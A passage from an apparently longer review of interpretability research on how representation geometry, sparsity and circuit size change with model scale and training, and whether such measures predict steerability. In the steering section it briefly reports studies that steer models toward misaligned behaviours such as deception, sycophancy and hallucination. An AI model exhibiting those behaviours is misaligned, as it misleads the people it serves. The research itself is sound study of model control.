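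They call this pattern tail-first growth because the extra width mostly adds directions with little variance, which form the tail of the spectrum. A hypothetical example shows why the two measures respond so differently. Suppose 10 strong directions share half of the variance equally and 100 weak directions share the other half equally. The effective rank is then 63 and the participation ratio is 36. If 200 weak directions share that half instead, the effective rank rises to 89, but the participation ratio rises only to 38.

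The participation ratio's growth is much less certain than the effective rank's. In the 70-million-parameter model, it was 11 at both the narrowest width and six times that width, then rose to 48 at seven times. For two of the three model sizes, the confidence interval around $\beta$ includes zero, so the data don't establish that the participation ratio grows with width.

Jha and Reagen conclude that wide layers leave much of their space underused. A spectrum alone can't establish this, because directions with little variance can account for most of an effect. In Oskin's small transformer, the direction with nearly all the variance restored only a few percent of the effect.

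### The optimizer changes the scaling law

In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, Jha and Reagen (2026) repeated the width experiment on a GPT-2-style model with 160 million parameters, using several optimizers, which are the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. AdamW is a standard choice. Muon and Dion are newer and even out each update across directions. The Dion variant discussed below also limits each update to a small number of directions.

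| Optimizer | $\beta$, effective rank | $\beta$, participation ratio | Effect of doubling the width on participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.66 | 0.29 | × 1.22 |
| AdamW, twice as many steps | 0.58 | 0.03 | × 1.02 |
| Dion, low-rank updates | 0.74 | 0.50 | × 1.41 |
| Muon | 0.96 | 0.82 | × 1.77 |

The models in the second and third rows predict text about equally well, but widening the layers raises the participation ratio in only one of them. How well a model predicts text therefore doesn't alone determine its geometry. The gap remained in a larger version with 350 million parameters, where the exponents for participation ratio were 0.46 with AdamW and 1.21 with Muon.

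Some of these exponents are rough, and AdamW's 0.29 comes from a fit that explains only a third of the variation. But the ranking of AdamW and Muon is fairly secure, because it also held when Jha and Reagen tried different learning rates. A forecast based only on AdamW models would have been poor for a Muon model of the same shape.

The effect of widening a model's layers can depend on where normalization happens. In the 2025 experiment, when normalization came after each block in a 250-million-parameter model, widening the layers concentrated most of the variance in one or two directions, and the model became useless at predicting text. Normalizing the weights prevented this collapse.

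### A smaller share of the neurons, but more of them

Released models are messier to compare because they differ in depth, data and training as well as in width, but they are the models people want to interpret. In November 2026, inneratom-ai studied 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needs on each token if its prediction loss may rise by 2.9%, the rise Tigges and colleagues had seen in a single model.

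In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Dividing each number by its share gives the total number of neurons:

$$\frac{14{,}000}{0.379} \approx 37{,}000, \qquad \frac{286{,}000}{0.215} \approx 1{,}330{,}000.$$

The total number of neurons grows 36-fold while the share used falls to 0.57 of its original value, so the number used grows about 20-fold (36 × 0.57 ≈ 20). One could therefore describe the same measurement as "larger models are sparser" or "larger models use twenty times as many neurons".

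The number also rises in the other three dense families (those without separate experts). The families cover very different size ranges, so the last column gives each rise per doubling of parameters, based on the models' nominal sizes.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | × 20.5 | × 1.58 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | × 6.1 | × 1.49 |
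| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | × 2.3 | × 1.35 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | × 1.4 | × 1.18 |

The number of neurons needed per token rises with model size in every family, but at different rates. At Gemma's rate, it would have risen 2.5-fold between the two Granite models, but it rose 1.4-fold. The families also start from different counts. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model needs fewer neurons per token than the 2-billion-parameter Granite model, so a model's count is hard to predict from its size alone.

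The number can rise even if concepts don't become more distributed, because a larger model may be doing more on each token. If each concept takes 50 neurons, 14,000 neurons are enough for 280 concepts and 286,000 are enough for 5,720. The count also adds up all the layers, so a deeper model gets a higher number even if each layer works as before. inneratom-ai attributes most of the rise between two mixture-of-experts Granite models to the extra layers.

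The loss budget probably also adds to the rise. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. The budget allows an increase of about 0.10 for a model with a loss of 3.5, but only about 0.06 for one with a loss of 2.0.

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support for the falling share. The researchers zeroed the weakest activations in Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen2.5 models until the models lost 1% of their accuracy on a set of tasks. Larger models generally tolerated more zeros. Tolerance also varied with the task. In LLaDA-8B, which writes text by gradually filling in masked words, the share of neurons that could be zeroed ranged from 51% on one benchmark to 83% on another.

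Szatkowski and colleagues also found that effective rank, as a share of width, fell with model size in Gemma and Llama. This share stayed roughly flat in the experiment with Llama-style models that differed only in feed-forward width. The results may disagree because the released models differ in much more than width. Using a fixed set of texts may also contribute, because it limits the effective rank and so lowers the share in wider layers.

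A side result matters more for forecasting, because it showed that effective rank alone was not enough to predict how many units one could remove. Two kinds of feed-forward activation had similar effective ranks, but far fewer values could be set to zero in one than in the other without much harm to the model's performance.

Architecture also affects how readable neurons are. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) compared mixture-of-experts models with dense ones, using probes limited to a few neurons. Expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and the difference grew as the router chose a smaller fraction of the experts. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ in how many concepts a typical neuron represents.

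### Width and interference

Measures based on neurons or variance cannot show how much room a model has for its concepts. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose that larger models make better predictions because they have more of this room. They used a toy network with $m$ dimensions, much like that of Elhage, Hume and colleagues. They made some features common and others rare, and adjusted the training rule to control how much superposition the network used.

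With weak superposition, the network represents roughly the $m$ most common features and ignores the rest, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, then

$$\text{loss} \propto \sum_{i>m} i^{-\alpha} \propto m^{-(\alpha-1)}.$$

At $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width cuts the loss by only 13%.

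With strong superposition, the network represents every feature and the loss comes from their overlaps. In a network of width $m$, a unit vector's squared overlaps with $m$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so its average squared overlap with a random direction is $1/m$. Doubling the width therefore halves this interference and the loss. In the toy model, this held for many patterns of feature frequency, but not when a few features were far more common than the rest.

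Liu and colleagues then examined four families of real models with 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix, which converts the final residual stream into scores for the next token. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly proportional to $1/m$. After they subtracted a constant for the part of language that no model can predict, the loss fell as $m^{-0.91}$. Token frequencies have an $\alpha$ close to 1, so under weak superposition the loss would barely improve as $m$ grew.

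The match in the loss is better evidence than the overlaps. Random vectors also overlap by $1/m$, so the overlaps don't show that training arranged the tokens in any special way. The loss isn't conclusive either, because wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. We also can't infer how a middle layer stores "deception" from the directions of tokens at the output.

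If the account also holds for concepts inside the model, greater width could make them easier to separate. With $k$ features active and width $m$, the typical false reading is about $\sqrt{k/m}$, which halves when the width quadruples but stays the same if $k$ quadruples too. Whether concepts become easier to separate therefore depends on how fast $k$ grows with width, which the scaling law for the loss doesn't determine.

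### Large models need fewer adjustments

An older result that seems to show larger models are simpler concerns the intrinsic dimension of a learning problem, which is unrelated to the intrinsic dimension of activations despite the shared name. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced the measure with an example of 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, where the weights in each group must add up to a given number. These ten constraints leave a 990-dimensional space of solutions, so the intrinsic dimension is 10.

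For a real network nobody can list the solutions, so Li and colleagues restrict training to a random subspace:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz.$$

Here $\theta_0$ holds the network's starting weights, $P$ is a fixed random matrix, and $z$ is a list of $d$ numbers, the only ones that training changes. The measured intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of the normal performance. It was about 750 for a network with 199,210 weights that recognizes handwritten digits. Across 20 such networks, the number of weights varied 24-fold but the intrinsic dimension only 1.33-fold.

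In pretrained language models, the dimension falls with size. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained models to recognize whether two sentences are paraphrases. BERT base needed 1,608 numbers and BERT large needed 1,037, while RoBERTa base needed 896 and RoBERTa large needed 207. They found the same trend across many other models. But with a simpler version of the method that doesn't scale each layer separately, BERT large needed 2,493 numbers, more than the 1,861 for BERT base.

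Pretraining probably explains much of the contrast with the digit networks, which started from random weights. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026), two small networks trained from scratch needed 14–32% of their parameters, while a small pretrained language model needed about 0.5% of its trainable parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports the most extreme case so far, in which tiny updates perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning, but only with large models and reinforcement learning.

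The value depends on how good a solution has to be. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the intrinsic dimension as the smallest dimension a random plane can have and still be certain to hit a solution. Under this definition, any bounded set of solutions has an intrinsic dimension equal to the number of weights, because a plane with fewer dimensions can always miss it. Practical versions therefore need some tolerance, such as the 90% threshold.

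These results don't measure how distributed a representation is, because the intrinsic dimension counts independent changes to the weights, and each of the 207 numbers for RoBERTa changes weights throughout the network. A low count can mean that the model already has the concept and needs only a small adjustment to use it, however many neurons the concept occupies. The intrinsic dimension of activations doesn't show the same fall. Mabrok's estimates peaked at about 20 in both small and larger models.

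### Are more capable models easier for people to read?

Human tests of image models come closer to what interpretability researchers care about. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six vision transformers. They showed people the images that most activated a feature, with heat maps of where it was active. Participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image, or described the feature in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

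Two of the models were trained to classify labelled images. On the clicking test, where 50 is chance, the larger scored 86 and the smaller 80. The other four were foundation models, trained on broader objectives for use in many tasks. They were the same size as the larger classifier but scored between 71 and 80, and people also described their features less accurately. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, even though it scored lowest on the clicking test.

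Only the two classifiers can be compared by size, and the larger one did better or about equally well. The rest of the experiment is about training and capability. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance because none of the correlations was significant. With only six models, however, a correlation must be above about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. Classification accuracy had a correlation of −0.48 with the clicking score, and image segmentation had a correlation of −0.77 with the quality of descriptions. The results rule out a strong tendency for more capable models to be easier to interpret, but they are compatible with the opposite tendency.

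One measure of spread did predict the human scores. Features that were active in a small region of the image were easier to point to (rank correlation 0.91) and to describe (0.99). This gives some support to the general idea that spread predicts difficulty, although six models are very few. The spread was also measured over the image, not over neurons or dimensions, and participants were interpreting features that an SAE had already found.

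Their work also casts doubt on earlier comparisons. In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested nine image models by asking people which of two new images would activate a unit, and found that more capable models weren't necessarily easier to interpret. When Colin and colleagues replaced the most informative example images with uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another, rather than the 50% expected by chance. Relative to these baselines, the ranking of the two models reversed.

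### What this leaves of the third premise

The forecasting claim's third premise is that distributedness is stable enough for a forecast to carry over from one model to another. The measure can change as models grow, as long as it changes in a similar way in the models used to make the forecast and the model being forecast. Forecasters would therefore need a separate curve of distributedness against model size for each measure, architecture and optimizer, and probably for each model family.

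Within one model family trained with one recipe, the premise is plausible for some measures. Effective rank grows fairly regularly with width, and the share of neurons needed per token falls with size in all four dense families. The premise is much weaker for the participation ratio, which barely grows with width under one optimizer but grows almost in proportion to it under another. For causal dimensionality, Sarkar and Deka's comparison of two model sizes doesn't settle whether the premise holds.

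Even the regular trends describe whole layers, or everything a model does on a token, rather than individual concepts. To forecast how hard "deception" will be to localize in a larger model, someone would have to measure how distributed that concept is in models of several sizes and check that this relates to difficulty in the same way at each size, which none of these experiments did.

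## How the measures change during training

A model's size and architecture stay fixed during training, so any change in its spectrum comes from the training itself. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked this change across saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 web texts through the model and recorded the last layer's vector at the final token. They then computed the effective rank and the decay exponent from the eigenvalues of these vectors' covariance matrix. The decay exponent rises as variance gathers in fewer directions.

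The training loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank fell, rose and then fell again.

### Three phases of pretraining

The first phase, warmup, coincides with the short period when the learning rate rises. The vectors quickly collapse onto a few dominant directions. At step 1,000, OLMo-2-7B produced repetitive text unrelated to its context.

In the second phase, which Li and colleagues call entropy-seeking, the effective rank grows two- to threefold. The model is mostly learning which tokens tend to follow short phrases. Li and colleagues showed this by comparing Pythia's predictions with those of a lookup program that finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. Agreement between the two peaked towards the end of this phase. This agreement mainly reflects memory for short phrases, because 72% of the runs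 found on a set of trivia questions were at most four tokens long.

In the third phase, called compression-seeking, variance concentrates in the dominant directions and the effective rank falls. Agreement with the lookup program levelled off or dropped slightly, while accuracy on the trivia questions rose sharply. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to use longer contexts. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in the second and third phases.

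A model therefore passes through the same effective rank at least twice, and has learned more by the second time. Effective rank at a single checkpoint isn't enough to tell whether the model is still expanding or already contracting. OLMo-2-7B went through another expansion and contraction later in training.

Compression also doesn't move the model's knowledge into the dominant directions. When Li and colleagues kept only the 10 directions with the most variance, Pythia-1B's accuracy on SciQ fell from 84% to 23%, about the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. When they deleted only those 10 directions, accuracy was 85%.

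### Why the spectrum expands and then contracts

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a toy network that turns each input into a short vector and then scores every possible class, much as a language model scores every token. The contraction required two conditions. Some classes had to be more common than others, as some words are, and the vector had to have too few dimensions to separate all the classes freely. The network then learned in this order:

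1. It separated the common classes, which account for most of the early error.
2. It became more confident about them, which stretched the vectors along more directions and raised the effective rank.
3. It began to separate the rare classes. With no free directions left, it reused existing ones and put most of the new information in the dominant direction, so the effective rank fell.

The effective rank falls partly because each direction's singular value grows at a rate proportional to its current size. This alone would not lower the effective rank, because doubling every singular value leaves their shares of the total unchanged. But the rate also depends on how well a direction lines up with the network's remaining errors, and in the third step the larger singular value grew faster.

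The contraction disappeared when the researchers made all classes equally common. It also disappeared when they used three dimensions for four classes, which is enough because four points can sit at the corners of a tetrahedron. Real language models meet both conditions for contraction, because some tokens are very rare and there are far more tokens than dimensions. The explanation is plausible, but the toy network is linear, and Li and colleagues describe their findings about real models as mainly correlational. The OLMo-2 and Pythia models were also all trained with AdamW, and Jha and Reagen found that participation ratio grew much less under AdamW than under Muon.

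### Post-training can move the count either way

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to favour the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers, such as solutions to maths problems, and rewards the correct ones. Li and colleagues followed Tülu-3.1-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, through these three stages in order. Its effective rank rose throughout supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell throughout RLVR.

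The contraction came with a narrower range of solutions. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition maths problems than its predecessor when given 16 tries per problem, but fewer when given 256. Two hypothetical models show how this can happen. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others would score 50% with any number of tries. A model with a 3% chance of solving any problem on each try would score 39% with 16 tries and almost 100% with 256.

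This evidence comes from one model and one sequence of stages, and fine-tuning on other data can have the opposite effect. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series (sequences of measurements, such as hourly temperatures). They measured the average effective rank across all 28 layers, on text and on time series.

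| Input | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Text | about 165 | about 25 |
| Time series | about 50 | about 27 |

The model also became much worse at predicting text. Before fine-tuning, its effective rank was already more than three times as high on text as on time series. During fine-tuning, the effective rank on time series rose in the middle layers and fell in the early and late ones, a difference that is lost in the averages.

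### An early lesson can last

The order of the training data can also affect a model's final spectrum. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a small transformer on 2.5 billion tokens of formal derivations, which apply logical rules one step at a time, such as deriving "Q" from "P implies Q" and "P". They then replaced the parts tied to the logical vocabulary, kept everything in between, and trained the resulting 254-million-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

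The effective rank rose early in the language training and later fell, as Li and colleagues also found. But the model that started with logic ended with a lower-rank representation than models that started with bracket sequences, simple algorithms such as sorting, or no symbolic data. The logic and bracket models finished with the same perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 11.07. So the choice of symbolic data, which made up about 2% of the training tokens and came before any ordinary text, affected the geometry of the final representation even though these two models predicted text equally well.

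The logic model also lost less accuracy when pruned. With a third of its weights removed, it was about as accurate as the unpruned model that had no symbolic training. Some of this is probably because it was more accurate before pruning, when it scored 87.4% on 17 language tasks and the other model scored 77.3%. It is fairer to compare the losses at 40% pruning, where the logic model lost 14% of its accuracy and the other two models that started with symbolic training lost an average of 27%. This suggests that a lower-rank model can perform its tasks with fewer weights, but it doesn't show that any one behaviour occupies a smaller part of the network.

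### Training a behaviour into a smaller circuit

If training affects spread, developers might be able to train spread away. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, tried this for one behaviour at a time. The method treats a transformer as a graph in which each edge carries the output of one attention head or MLP layer to a later one. GPT-2 has 2,041 edges by this count, and Qwen3-4B has 43,993. Each round has four steps:

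1. Estimate from gradients how much each edge matters to the behaviour.
2. Close the weakest 30%. A closed edge carries the activation from a matching prompt with a different correct answer.
3. Train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, until the model's outputs through the remaining edges resemble the original model's.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the behaviour stays within 5 percentage points and perplexity on a mixed set of texts rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

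Senthil Kumar ran this on four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In indirect object identification, the model has to complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In induction, it continues a repeated pair of words. The third behaviour is making a verb agree with its subject despite a distracting noun, and the fourth is filling in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

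| Behaviour | Median edges | Range across models | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 38 | 4 to 169 | 17.7 × |
| Induction | 98 | 3 to 404 | 18.2 × |
| Verb agreement | 234 | 125 to 1,054 | 5.1 × |
| Python documentation | 497 | 3 to 1,877 | 2.7 × |

The last column compares each circuit with the one the strongest standard method found in the unmodified model. The condensed circuit was smaller in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. When Senthil Kumar ran the same search without the adapter, the circuits were 7.4 times as large on average, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights. Training the adapter without closing any edges had almost no effect.

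The behaviour does depend on the remaining edges. Closing them and leaving all the others open reduced accuracy on indirect objects from 99% to 52%, which is about chance. Closing the same number of random edges left accuracy at 98%.

The smaller circuits came with worse text prediction. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which was not part of the 5% check, rose by a median of 9% and in the worst case by about 70%. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 5 to 7 points. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues had assigned roles in indirect object identification to 26 of GPT-2's heads. The condensed circuit left out nine of them, including three backup heads, which mostly take over when researchers disable the main ones. Condensation can therefore make a circuit smaller partly by removing redundancy in the original model.

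Condensing indirect object identification made it 16 times easier to localize by edge count but left the other three behaviours as they were, so the method doesn't make a model less distributed in general. It also needs matched pairs of prompts that isolate the behaviour, which are easy to write for verb agreement but much harder for something like deception.

Ordinary fine-tuning also concentrated the behaviours somewhat. Senthil Kumar found that the participation ratio of the edges' estimated effects fell to 0.76 of its initial value after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.51 after DPO. However, DPO multiplied perplexity by 12.9, so the 0.51 figure describes a badly damaged model. In Tülu, the same two kinds of training raised the effective rank of the activations. The two experiments used different models, data and measures. Their results are also compatible, because a model's activations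 can spread out while a particular behaviour comes to depend on fewer connections.

### Building the concepts in

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable language models, tries to avoid the search altogether. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, which has a concept layer between the last transformer layer and the output. The layer rewrites the final vector $h$ as a sum:

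$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,000 labelled concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a weighted sum of vectors for about three times as many unlabelled ones, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Training rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts, keeping $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$ independent, and making $\varepsilon$ small. Because the output scores are linear in $h$, anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to each token's score.

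Madsen and colleagues claim that interpretability improves with scale. Their company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, so the numbers are worth checking closely. Four measures improved as training compute increased a thousandfold, both in models that predict the next token and in models that fill in masked tokens. The researchers also used the smaller models to predict the values for Steerling-8B, once from total compute and once from model size and amount of data as separate variables.

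| Measure | Better if | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$ | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of the output score from concepts | higher | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Match between concept vectors and their labels (1 to 5) | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

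Madsen and colleagues emphasize that dependence was better than predicted from compute. But it was two and a half times the value predicted from size and data, and that prediction fits the smaller models better.

The 88% share is also less impressive because it includes the unlabelled concepts. If the labelled concepts contributed 1 to a score, the unlabelled ones 6 and the remainder 1, the share would be 7/8, but people could name the source of only an eighth of the score. The error of 0.002 may not be much lower than a model could get without using the passage at all. If a typical passage had 10 of the 33,000 labels, a model that always predicted the average frequency would have an error of about 0.003.

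The last measure is the best evidence for the claim. Another language model judged whether the tokens each concept vector promotes fit the concept's label, and training did not directly reward this match. But the measures are defined only for models with a concept layer, so their improvement is not evidence about ordinary models.

More training didn't always help. In the last third of Steerling-8B's pretraining, the dependence between labelled and unlabelled parts rose sharply, and a late checkpoint could not be steered reliably through the concept layer. The developers attribute the rise to their training schedule, which hid too much of the text and relied increasingly on the model's own concept predictions.

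The layer does not remove distributed representation either. Madsen and colleagues write that it sidesteps superposition because each concept has its own vector. But to save parameters, they confine the vectors of roughly 100,000 unlabelled concepts to a 256-dimensional subspace, so these vectors must overlap heavily. The layer also comes after the rest of the network, which can still spread a concept over any number of neurons. The researchers tried removing the remainder $\varepsilon$, which would have forced everything through the concepts, but they kept it because removing it hurt the model's capabilities too much.

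### Old maps of a retrained model

Training can change which components carry a behaviour as well as how many. Senthil Kumar cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning preserved what a circuit does but changed the heads involved, or left an earlier localization out of date. The condensed GPT-2 circuit is an extreme example, since its training aimed to change the circuit. Only 17 of its 24 heads were among the 26 in the earlier map. Circuits also vary randomly between training runs, and two condensed circuits for indirect objects trained from the same starting model typically shared only about half of the edges found in either.

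A larger map is more likely to survive later training, but it may have to include so many components that it no longer localizes much. Senthil Kumar ranked the edges of each original model by estimated importance and found that including every edge of the condensed circuit required a median of the top 13% of the list. In Qwen3-4B that would be about 5,700 edges, while the condensed circuits had between 88 and 608.

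### A forecast belongs to one checkpoint

These results weaken the third premise, that spread is stable enough for forecasts to transfer between models. Measured spread depends partly on how long the model has trained, which data came first and what kind of post-training followed. A forecast calibrated on base models may therefore fail on the chat models made from them. Researchers would at least have to measure spread again after post-training, on the same texts.

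A weaker form of the premise could hold if training changed how spread out the behaviours are but not their order, because a researcher deciding what to study first needs only the order. The condensed circuits give mixed support for this. In both Llama models and in Qwen3-0.6B, indirect objects needed the fewest edges, followed by induction, verb agreement and Python documentation. In Gemma-3-1B, Python documentation tied with induction for the fewest, at three edges each. Part of that difference comes from the stopping rule, because the perplexity limit often stopped the pruning in the other families but rarely did in Gemma.

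## Whether geometry predicts which behaviours can be steered

Researchers can steer dozens of behaviours with one procedure and score them all the same way, so steering is the most direct test so far of the forecasting claim's fourth premise, that localizing a behaviour gets harder as spread increases. The usual steering vector is the average residual-stream activation on examples with the behaviour minus the average on examples without it.

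Steering a behaviour with a vector does not fully localize it, because the vector may be neither necessary for the behaviour nor specific to it. Steering rarely fails completely. Almost all of the 1,036 concept vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues built had some effect, so it is more useful to predict how well and how reliably a behaviour responds than whether it responds at all.

### When the examples agree on a direction

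Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each behaviour has its own set of two-choice questions. One set, for example, offers small rewards now or larger ones later, and choosing the immediate reward counts as short-sighted. For each of 250 questions, Braun appended the answer that matches the behaviour, then the answer that doesn't, and recorded both activations at layer 13 of 32. Call the difference between them $\Delta_i$ for question $i$. The steering vector $s$ is the average of these differences, and directional agreement is their mean cosine similarity with it:

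$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta_i\cdot s}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|s\|}.$$

The matching answer is sometimes "A" and sometimes "B", so each difference reflects the letter as well as the behaviour. In this invented example, the first coordinate represents the behaviour and the second represents the letter.

| | Differences | Steering vector | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong behaviour | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0.95 |
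| Weak behaviour | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.32 |

Braun then steered the model on 500 new questions per behaviour and measured how much each vector raised the score of the matching answer relative to the other answer. Steering lowered this relative score on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Behaviours with higher directional agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering lowered the score, and both rank correlations were statistically significant.

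Separability predicted success too. Braun projected all the activations onto the line through the two averages and computed the discriminability index, the distance between the averages divided by the typical spread around them:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(v_+ + v_-)}}.$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of each group's projections. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.65, $d'$ is about 3.1 and the groups barely overlap. With standard deviations of 2, $d'$ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. Directional agreement and $d'$ were correlated across the 36 behaviours, but they can differ because agreement compares two answers to the same question, whereas $d'$ also falls if the questions are scattered along the line.

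Part of the correlation with effect size may just reflect the lengths of the steering vectors. Braun added each vector without rescaling it, and a vector is longer when the individual differences agree more. In the example, all four differences are equally long, but the strong behaviour's steering vector is three times as long as the weak one's. In the real data, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The share of questions on which steering backfires is better evidence, because lengthening a vector doesn't correct its direction.

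Another of Braun's experiments is evidence against the idea that directional agreement causes good steering. Prompts that instructed the model to show or avoid the behaviour raised agreement, but the vectors made from them steered no better. With every type of prompt, steering still moved the answers to between 29% and 43% of questions the wrong way. An instruction shared by all the examples probably adds the same shift to every difference, so the differences agree even if the shift has little to do with the behaviour. Agreement can therefore be used to rank behaviours by how well they can be steered only if the prompts are of the same type.

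*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same work, concludes that steering is unreliable when a behaviour has no coherent direction. The example allows another explanation. Its weak behaviour has a perfectly coherent direction, (1, 0), and agreement is low only because the letters "A" and "B" differ so much. Earlier researchers had traced some of the unreliability to models' preferences for particular answer tokens.

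### The size of the difference predicts nothing

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including pirate speech, double spacing, deception and imitating Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they built a steering vector at layer 15 from 200 examples. GPT-4.1 scored the model's free-text answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behaviour.

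The separation between the positive and negative examples did not predict the average score. The correlation was −0.045, the rank correlation was −0.122, and separation explained 0.2% of the variance. With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a strong relationship is unlikely.

This contradicts Braun's result less directly than it seems to, because the distance between two averages is only the numerator of $d'$. Averages 10 apart with a standard deviation of 10 give a $d'$ of 1, while averages 2 apart with a standard deviation of 0.5 give a $d'$ of 4. Bas and Novak also describe their predictor inconsistently, once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in the judge's scores for the training examples. If it was the difference in scores, their result isn't about geometry.

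The type of behaviour mattered more. Bas and Novak compared steering with simply telling the same model to take on the trait or persona.

| Type of behaviour | Score when steered | Score when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They suggest that steering can shift a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate Marie Curie. This is plausible, but the scores measure how much of the behaviour appeared, not how much steering added. A chat model that is already agreeable would score well on agreeableness even if the steering vector had no effect. The steered answers were also much less coherent, with an average coherence score of 49 compared with about 88 for the prompted answers.

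### Good layers are easier to predict than single answers

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used $d'$ to choose which layer to steer. They tested five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in three newer models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 steered runs per behaviour. Steering only at the layer with the highest $d'$ takes five runs, and on multiple-choice questions it gave a median of 83% of the full search's improvement. Trying the top three layers gave 97%.

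The method did worst on hallucination. In Gemma-2-9B, steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ raised the share of matching answers from 32% to 72%, but the best layer reached 96%. Small differences between scores are weak evidence, because each test set had only 50 questions and a score of 80% has a standard error of about 6 points.

Hundia and colleagues also built vectors from full written answers. Layer selection still worked, and the top three layers achieved a median of 90–100% of the best improvement, depending on which tokens the vectors came from. Predicting success on a single prompt was much harder. An activation's position along the steering line helped predict success on multiple-choice questions if the behaviour had a high $d'$, but in open-ended text the results varied across behaviours and models.

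Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer a reason why single cases might resist prediction. Consider again the three concepts that share a plane at angles of 120 degrees. A difference of (1, 0) between two activations can mean one unit more of the first concept. It can also mean one unit less of both the others, because

$$-(-0.5,\,0.87) - (-0.5,\,-0.87) = (1,\,0).$$

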